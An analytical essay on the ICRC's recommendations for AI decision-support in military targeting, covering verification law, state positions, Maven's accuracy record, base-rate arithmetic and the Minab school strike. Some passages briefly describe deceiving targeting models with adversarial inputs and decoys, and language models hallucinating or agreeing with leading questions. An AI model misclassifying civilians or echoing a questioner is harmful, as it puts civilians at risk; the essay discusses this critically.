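The ICRC doubts even the promise of greater accuracy. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council, ICRC chief legal officer Cordula Droege recalled that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. She added that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can learn little from it about error rates. An army with a very accurate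 system can still kill more civilians than before if it carries out many more strikes or accepts more civilian deaths in each.

### When nothing else is available in time

Suppose rockets are landing on a base. A radar tracks them, and software calculates their launch point and recommends firing back at it. The launchers will drive away within minutes, and the commander has no drone overhead and nobody to call. A ban on relying solely on the software's output seems to forbid returning fire. Such situations may become more common. The United Kingdom told the United Nations that AI is likely to compress decision times dramatically and "may require responses at machine speed".

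Two of the three demands in recommendation 13, to assess sources and to cross-check against other intelligence, cover only what is "reasonably available", and this commander has almost nothing available. The ban on sole reliance has no such limit, so read literally, it forbids the commander to fire. But the ICRC's reason for the ban is that other sources may reveal an error, which doesn't apply when there are no other sources. It is therefore sensible to read the same limit into the ban, though the ICRC would have done better to state it.

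Commanders also almost always have some other information. The explosions on the base are evidence that someone nearby is attacking it. The radar cannot show who lives around the launch point, but a commander can check a map of schools, hospitals and camps, drawn up before the battle, in seconds. For fighting in cities, the ICRC has recommended gathering information about civilians from public online sources, and it accepts that AI tools can probably help collect it. Much of the checking can therefore happen in advance.

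A force that creates its own shortage of time has a much weaker excuse for not verifying, at least if Wolf is right that the duty to verify also covers the choice of method. Recommendation 15 says armed forces should consider preserving what soldiers call tactical patience, if necessary by deliberately slowing down at certain points. For example, if the warehouse with the suspected rockets will still be there tomorrow, the force has time to call the aid agency.

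Harder cases fall between the base under fire and the warehouse. For example, an enemy commander's phone, missing for months, appears in a moving car. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the opportunity may last only ten minutes, and the only evidence that he is in the car is a software match. Whether another source is "reasonably" available depends on how much risk of losing him the attacker should accept to protect whoever is actually in the car. Neither the law nor the ICRC gives a figure for the acceptable risk.

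### Which part is law and which is policy

Other parts of the annex distinguish more clearly between legal requirements and good practice. In recommendation 7, the ICRC writes that states must include decision-support systems in their legal reviews where these form part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It then suggests reviewing all systems used in decisions to attack or detain, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". Recommendation 13 does not make this distinction. It uses "must" for assessing all sources and "must not" for sole reliance on a machine output, but "need to" for cross-checking. The softer verb may mean that the ICRC was less sure of the legal basis, or the difference may not be significant.

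States already have a legal duty to assess all reasonably available information, some by treaty and the rest under customary law that is much the same. The ICRC's view is that existing law also requires a person to make the assessment. That is hard to dispute, because Article 57 is addressed to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and software cannot hold legal duties.

These duties prohibit an officer from judging an attack lawful on an AI output alone when other information is reasonably available and could change that judgment. The ICRC described this position accurately in 2024 when it said that reliance on one output was "unlikely" to satisfy the obligation. A complete ban on sole reliance goes further than the law requires, and the additional restriction is a matter of policy.

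Cross-checking is also partly a legal requirement, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target will usually require some test of an AI output. But no treaty prescribes the test, and a commander might verify a target just as well by sending a patrol to look at it as by comparing the output with files. Cross-checking, which the ICRC recommends for general use, is one good method. The articles on attacks do not apply to detention, so any legal duty to cross-check there has to come from other rules.

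The distinction would matter in an investigation. An officer who approved the warehouse strike without opening the aid agency's message would have a legal problem even if the ICRC had never written about AI. The commander who returned fire at the launchers after a glance at the map, with no other information available, would at most have departed from a literal reading of the ICRC's advice.

There is still a good case for making policy stricter than the law. Officers under pressure can easily persuade themselves that no other information was reasonably available, and are hard to prove wrong afterwards. A rule of "never on the output alone" is easier to teach and to check than a standard that depends on the circumstances. The rule causes problems in the few cases like the rocket attack, but an army could handle those with a narrow exception for units under fire.

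### What states have said

A practice becomes binding custom only if states generally follow it because they think the law requires it. The views the United Nations collected from states in 2025 are evidence of what governments think, but not of what their armies do. The report containing those views is the Secretary-General's first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. It includes replies from 31 states, but none from the United States.

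Four of the replies come close to recommendation 13:

- France wants the operator or military leader to be able to use their own judgement in verifying whether results comply with orders and with the law.
- Spain wants to ensure that critical decisions are "not delegated exclusively to AI".
- El Salvador accepts AI that informs decisions in specific contexts, but not AI that replaces human reasoning.
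- Switzerland warns that software which identifies objects correctly may still lack the contextual understanding that the law requires, and so lead to unlawful strikes. It also mentions detention.

All four would reject rubber-stamping. None tells users to compare an output with other intelligence, although the French position comes closest, because it makes the user responsible for testing the result. Switzerland fears that commanders who receive a recommendation without clear reasoning will "either blindly follow flawed guidance or waste critical time questioning it". It sees explainable systems as the answer to both problems, and these would also make cross-checking quicker.

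Other governments describe the problem without proposing cross-checking as a remedy. Pakistan fears that commanders will overlook intuition, context or caution. The United Kingdom expects that operators could put too much trust in outputs whose assumptions and flaws they do not fully understand. Ukraine, which uses military AI in its war with Russia, warns that humans could lose control over critical military processes if they rely on AI too much. One of Israel's practical measures is that personnel should exercise "appropriate care" in using military AI, which could include cross-checking but is too vague for an officer to know what to do.

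The disagreement is mainly about new rules. South Korea considers it premature to adopt binding instruments before there is a shared understanding of what responsible use means. Russia sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons systems, although its argument concerns weapons more than decision support. Neither position conflicts with the part of recommendation 13 that restates existing law. Iran's position might, because Iran considers it premature to assert that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. But humanitarian law applied to air strikes before anyone used AI to plan them, and it still applies when a person orders one on the advice of software. Iran is not arguing for freedom from rules either, since it would prefer a binding treaty to political declarations.

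The General Assembly has affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General calls this affirmation an important baseline and adds that important questions about *how* the law applies remain open. One is how much a commander must check before accepting a recommendation, and the replies do not contain enough agreement to settle it.

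### The Global Commission and the 2026 talks

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023 to develop guidance for states, armed forces and industry. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out three guiding principles. One is that engineers must build AI systems so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. Another is that institutions must use training and system design to help the people who use AI exercise "informed human agency".

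Responsibility alone would not satisfy recommendation 13. An officer can be fully responsible for a strike after looking only at the output. The word "informed" sets a higher standard, because an officer who knows only what the system displays is poorly informed about whether the system is right. Among its five core recommendations, the commission uses the phrase "at a legally binding level" only for keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. For human responsibility in other uses of military AI, it relies on national policies, backed by training and rigorous testing.

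Governments took up the subject again in 2026, after the General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly also asked for a factual summary of the exchanges to go to its First Committee. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the December resolution, after voting for a similar one in 2024.

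*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a meeting on military AI held from 15 to 17 June, the first of its kind under UN auspices. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of them, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures. The United States, whose forces had used Maven to help find targets in Iran months earlier, did not attend. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to prepare ideas for the General Assembly's autumn session.

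Neither a ban on AI in targeting nor an agreement to exchange information would have made recommendation 13 binding. A ban would have left no targeting outputs to cross-check, and an agreement to exchange information would not have obliged anyone to check them.

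## Why an AI output can be inaccurate

The way an error in an AI output arose determines which check would reveal it. A second look at the video may show that software mistook a water tank for a missile, but it will not show that the armed men beside the tank are village guards rather than fighters. Some errors begin in the pictures that developers use to train a model, and others in the summary that a commander reads. Missing or outdated data can also cause errors in an otherwise sound system, as old addresses did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

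### Labels, terrain and disguise

Training one computer-vision algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. If labellers mistake lorries full of drainage pipes for rocket launchers, the model will learn to flag such lorries. Testing may not reveal the fault, because developers often test the model on images set aside from the same collection. If those images have the same wrong labels, the test will count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

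Labels for targeting also need to be unusually exact. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may depend on telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. Pierson adds that images of non-targets often matter as much as images of targets, and that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model.

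A model trained on perfectly labelled data can still fail in a place that looks different from that data. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson said in a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026) that US staff collected more satellite images and got technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, after which the software began to find Russian vehicles. Developers can often fix this kind of error, but only once someone has noticed it. The first weeks in a new theatre are likely to be the worst, because nobody yet knows how badly the model is performing.

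Enemies also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete, and that some methods of tricking a model leave no sign a human operator would notice. Simple tricks such as decoys also hinder Maven, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. A plywood tank that draws a missile mainly costs the attacker money, but a trick that makes a harmless place look military puts civilians in more danger. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) mentions inputs designed to make software classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. An armed group could get a similar result by parking a dummy launcher beside a clinic.

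### Proxies for legal status

No sensor can record whether a man belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Developers therefore use measurable signs that often accompany membership or participation, such as a weapon, a phone contact or a regular route. These proxies can mislead even when the software measures them perfectly. Police officers, for example, carry guns, and the ICRC includes them among the people whom biased outputs could put at greater risk.

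Viveros Álvarez gives hypothetical cases in which a system flags someone who went to the same school as an enemy commander, or counts all civilian men as combatants. In another, it treats every school bus as a target because fighters once used one.

People use crude proxies as well. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa in 2017, has said that US forces in Somalia considered all military-age men legitimate targets if they were seen with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in territory it held. If developers trained a model on records of such strikes, it would learn the same rule. Its users would then see a score with no sign of the assumption behind it.

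An attack in Ukraine shows the danger of using an object as a proxy for a lawful target. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes Russian drones that flew beyond their operators' control towards Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and the drones had found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing them all. These drones were autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems, and the immediate cause of the deaths was bad navigation. But a canister that supplies a tank unit looks the same as one that supplies a family's generator, and Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime in any case.

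Proxies are likely to become more important as the software takes on harder tasks. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, told ExecutiveGov that the next stage of Maven would detect potential threats instead of only identifying objects, using new models for equipment "or even behaviors". Developers can test a tank detector by looking at the tank, but to test a threat detector they need to know what the person intended. They may never find out if the person died in the strike.

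### Errors that pass from one program to the next

When several programs work in sequence, small error rates compound. If each of five programs is right 95% of the time when it receives correct input, and any error makes the final result wrong, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The commander may see only the last program's confidence score, which could still be 95%. Pierson writes that US intelligence agencies have no clear doctrine for how confidence, uncertainty and error carry from one analytic product to the next.

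Large language models add another kind of error, known as hallucination, because they can produce statements that appear in none of their sources. The Maven Smart System combines generative AI with computer vision, according to CSIS, so a hallucinated statement can appear on the same screen as a detection. Manson said in March 2026 that language models were speeding up the process that led to a decision, but were not themselves finding the targets in Iran.

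Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise the intelligence on a warehouse. The only report is from an informer who saw men carrying "long pipes", but the model writes that two informers saw rockets. This sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, and there is no blurred image beside it to make the analyst suspicious. If the analyst pastes the false sentence into the target file, the next summary can cite that file as its source.

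The wording of a question can also influence the answer because, as Manson pointed out, language models tend to agree with the questioner. "What shows that this is a rocket store?" may get a more confident answer than "What is this building used for?" Manson mentioned that designers can make a model check its own answer before the user sees it as one possible safeguard, but in the warehouse example, reading the informer's report would be a better safeguard.

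### How 990 civilians can end up on a list with 900 fighters

A system can do well on every measure its developers publish and still flag more civilians than fighters, if fighters are rare. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The base rate, meaning the share of genuine targets among everyone screened, is 1%. If the system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians.

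| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,890 people flagged, 900 are fighters, so about 48% of the flags are correct. Each civilian had only a 1% chance of being flagged, but civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so 1% of the civilians is more people than 90% of the fighters.

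The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of fighters the system finds, and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 0.48.

The share of the software's flags that are correct depends on how common fighters are where it is used. If one person in ten is a fighter, 91% of its flags are right, but if one in a thousand is, only 8% are. A developer who tested it on 500 fighters and 500 civilians would get 450 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, and could honestly advertise that 99% of its flags were correct. When the buyer used it in the city, about half of the flags would be wrong, even though neither the software nor the test was faulty.

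A flag raises the chance that a person is a fighter from 1% to 48%. That is a good reason to find out more about the person, but it is much too weak a basis for an attack, because the person is still slightly more likely not to be a fighter.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

A claim that a system is "90% accurate" could describe any of these results in the same city:

| What is 90% | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
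|---|---|---|---|
| The share of fighters found, with 1% of civilians wrongly flagged | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| The share of each group, fighters and civilians, that the system classifies correctly | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| The share of flags that are right, if the system also finds 90% of fighters | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The number of civilians on the list varies from 100 to 9,900, although the headline figure is the same. Someone deciding on an attack most needs to know what share of flags are right, and that share depends on the base rate. The error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, is equally hard to interpret without knowing what it measures.

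The share of *all* people classified correctly is even less informative. In the original example it is 98.9%, because the system correctly does not flag 98,010 civilians. A program that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

A confidence score applies to a single output. A score of 90% is meaningful only if about nine in ten outputs with that score have turned out to be right in similar conditions. A model whose scores matched its accuracy in Afghanistan could give equally high scores in the Philippines while being wrong much more often.

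Someone also has to choose how high a score must be before a person goes on the list. If a headquarters wants more targets, it can lower this threshold. Suppose that with the lower threshold, the system finds 95% of the fighters but also flags 3% of everyone else. The list grows from 1,890 people to 3,920. It gains 50 fighters and 1,980 civilians, and the share of correct flags falls from 48% to 24%, although only the threshold has changed. A commander who sees only the names would not know about the change, so the list should show the threshold and the date it was last changed.

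### Maven's record

Most public figures for Maven's accuracy are old, and they measure different things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that when Maven's software first came into use, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news report, relays Manson's finding that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

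In the best-known comparison, made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy could fall below 30% in bad conditions, which Airwars links to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. These figures suggest that the analysts were clearly better at recognising objects. They don't include how often the analysts or the software reported something that was not there, which is the error that matters most to people living nearby.

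These figures are more than two years old, and developers have had time to retrain the models since. Pierson describes computer vision as mature and sometimes better than human analysts at detecting or classifying objects, and the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page claims that Maven can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". The 60% figure is therefore not a safe estimate for the software used against Iran in 2026. But a commander cannot work out from "high accuracy" what share of today's flags are wrong.

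Poor record-keeping makes accuracy in combat even harder to establish. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, said afterwards that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the military cannot tell which strikes relied on AI, it cannot work out how often AI contributed to a mistake.

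### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that while most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The account draws on Manson's book and a survivor's interview with the US broadcaster NPR.

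The survivor, a 35-year-old man named Barakat, said two friends were driving him home from their work at an olive press when helicopters arrived. The attack blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

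The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If the men inside were fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid, the software may have saved American lives, but if they were farm workers, as Barakat says, it helped to kill two civilians. The detection would have been the same in both cases, so it is not evidence of who was in the vehicle. More accurate object recognition would not have helped, since "vehicle" was already correct.

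The commander had good reason to worry about an unexpected vehicle during a raid, and probably had little time. But it might have been possible to see from the air whether the vehicle was heading for the compound, where it had come from, and whether anyone in it was armed. Whether the attack was lawful depends largely on what the commander knew, or could have learned in time, about facts like these.

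### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to find out how Maven's arrival affected civilians in Somalia. According to Manson, US forces introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars tracks alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007, which allowed a comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

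| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares about 9 strikes in the earlier period with a little over 30 in the later one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

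Other things changed in 2017. In March, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Shabibi acknowledges these factors. The looser rules did not coincide exactly with Maven's arrival, since they were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period. But they could easily explain much of the increase in strikes.

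The troops in Somalia may also have made little use of Maven at first. Kraus recounts that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, and only gradually discovered, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. They were therefore not using Maven for part of the "after" period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so some of the difference could also reflect changes in who was counting and how.

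The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept, which published the study jointly with Airwars, used the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is true, but readers may assume that AI caused the rise. The study's more modest finding, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is better supported than that inference, though the same data do not show that Maven increased harm either.

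### The case that AI protects civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that people make terrible mistakes without AI. During the US withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike that did not use Maven killed 10 civilians. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who blamed Google's withdrawal from the project and argued that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another, who had seen US forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

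Software does not get tired of watching video, which is one reason to take the argument seriously. During an early raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. The same ability could reveal a child walking into a courtyard, and Kraus thinks it is easy to see how AI could save lives by detecting civilians and warning signs that people miss. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept more broadly that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

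But neither story from the Maven team is a test of the software. We don't know what an algorithm would have reported in Kabul, or whether anyone would have acted on it. The effect depends largely on what developers train the software to detect, since marking vehicles will give armed forces more vehicles to attack, while marking children can give a commander a reason to stop. Armed forces could measure the software's effect by showing two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without, recorded footage in which the civilians present are already known, and counting how many each group misses.

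Better recognition could also come with more attacks. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If forces struck the same fraction of targets as before, the share of strikes that were mistaken would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

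## Why an AI output can be incomplete: the strike on the Minab school

An AI output is incomplete when the system lacked a fact that would have changed it. Perhaps nobody collected that fact because, for example, no drone had flown over the area. The system's data may have been correct when recorded but gone out of date since. Another agency may keep the fact in a system that isn't linked to the commander's. Software that merges sources may drop it, for instance by copying a building's category from an old file without the date or the analyst's remark beside it.

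The software can work correctly in all of these cases. If a database lists a site as a "naval facility", a program that puts that label on a map has made no processing error, even if the navy left years ago. A missing report is harder to notice than a blurred image because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

Even if only one military site in a thousand passed into civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 sites with ten-year-old records would include about ten civilian ones.

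### The school and the naval base

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. According to Amnesty International (2026), the provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45, an hour after the air campaign began. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which US forces were attacking.

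President Trump initially blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Those data labelled the school building as a military target, so the missiles seem to have hit the building CENTCOM aimed at. Two people told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to a US strike.

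The school building had once been part of the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined satellite images showing that between February and September 2016 a wall went up between it and the base, and a street entrance opened with no security post. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

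Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New York Times cited Iranian officials who gave a total of at least 175. The Minab prosecutor's final count, relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Kalinin's *Удар США по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, reports that Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is probably the best, because it is itemised and an Iranian official has no obvious reason to understate the number. It includes 73 boys, although most reports describe a girls' school.

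Nearly all the evidence about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Many outlets repeated the same few stories by CNN, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, so the number of articles that agree on a detail is a poor guide to how well established it is.

### The analyst's note that never reached the target database

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the naval site seemed to have become a school and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. According to the newspaper's sources, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official database either.

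Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked what procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026). Repeated reviews of this kind can do harm because each one makes a record look better supported, even if the reviewer has only confirmed that the old label is still there.

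The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were already 10 or 20 years old.

Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. As the war approached, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish outlet's account of CNN's reporting, they started with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed sites came later, and nobody updated the Minab base's record, which was more than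 ten years old.

That order had a military reason, because a mobile launcher's position can be out of date within hours. But fixed sites are the easiest to check in advance. An analyst could have confirmed what stood on the Minab site weeks before the war, and that information would almost certainly still have been correct on the first morning.

When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with satellite imagery from the NGA. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, some three years after the wall went up, and would have shown it. Up-to-date images would have been better, but someone could have found the error by looking carefully at the old ones, as the analyst apparently did in 2019.

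### The warnings and the optional review

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that the military's target-development database had automatically flagged intelligence on some Iranian targets as years out of date and in need of rechecking. A target could go on a strike list only if a senior officer approved it. Senior commanders approved the lists despite the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

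If this account is correct, the commanders knew that their information was incomplete but not what was missing. Nothing in the reports suggests that the warnings mentioned a school. If many other targets carried the same warning, Minab may not have stood out. A commander who had seen hundreds of these warnings, and knew that most old records were still accurate, could easily have come to treat them as a formality. That would explain the decision but not justify it, because each warning was still a reason to check the target.

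US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

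Vetting alone might not have been enough. Checking the Minab target only against MIDB would have been as circular as the database checks before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

### Did AI play a part?

Within days of the strike, critics blamed AI. On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) rejected this in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists. The Minab base was a "deliberate target", probably from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials had also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

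The dates support part of this argument. The label "military" was correct until about 2016, and Project Maven began only in 2017, so the software cannot have created the original record. The Decoder's statement that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day does not change this. (The New York Times gives a more limited description, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.)

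Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. This argument is weaker, because CENTCOM already had Maven and the strike still went ahead. Computer-vision software could have caught the error by comparing old and new satellite images, but only if someone asked for the comparison, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

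In September, Bloomberg reported a different finding, citing people with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry. As Kalinin summarises it, the strike resulted from faulty intelligence analysis, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in Maven. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

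Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts are mostly compatible. People put the school on the list and left it there, but some of their colleagues may have checked less carefully because they thought Maven was checking for them. AI would then have contributed to the deaths without producing a wrong output. An accuracy test of Maven would not reveal this form of automation bias, because the staff would have been relying on a check that the software may never have performed.

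The evidence for this is still limited, and it doesn't show that the officers who approved the Minab target were among those who trusted Maven to find old data. CENTCOM staff and Palantir also have an interest in the answer, since the staff look better if the software misled them and Palantir looks better if the data were at fault.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. In *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), an analysis for the legal website Just Security, retired US Army lawyer Orenstein raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" the old label by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

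Laundering could happen if Maven imported the label from the database without the attached date or warning. The user would then see a "military" symbol with no warning among thousands of up-to-date ones. CNN's reporting suggests otherwise, because it describes commanders who had the warnings and bypassed them. But the senior officers who approved the lists may not have seen the same screen as the staff who prepared the strikes. Maven's logs could show what each group saw.

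### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted an initial report in April, which CENTCOM then kept. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators demanded the full report by 20 July, along with a version fit for public release.

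On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. According to Crust News, Bloomberg's sources again listed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI among the report's findings. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December.

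CENTCOM also had not ordered another review that could have helped explain the error. After a noteworthy strike, DIA analysts almost always carry out a third stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had asked for this stage by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to what the investigators learned from interviews. The US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases could have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

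### What was reasonably available, and to whom

The meaning of "reasonably available" depends partly on whose knowledge counts, and different people could have known different things about the school.

| Information | Who had it or could easily have got it | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of the wall, entrances and sports field | The NGA, and anyone with commercial images | The building was no longer part of the base |
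| The 2019 note | The analyst and others who used the same tool | The site looked like a school |
| The school's website and business listing | Anyone who searched online | There was a school at that location |
| Warnings about old data | Users of the target database and, reportedly, senior commanders | The label needed checking |
| An image from December 2025 with dozens of children in the yard | Anyone with access to recent satellite images | The school was in use |

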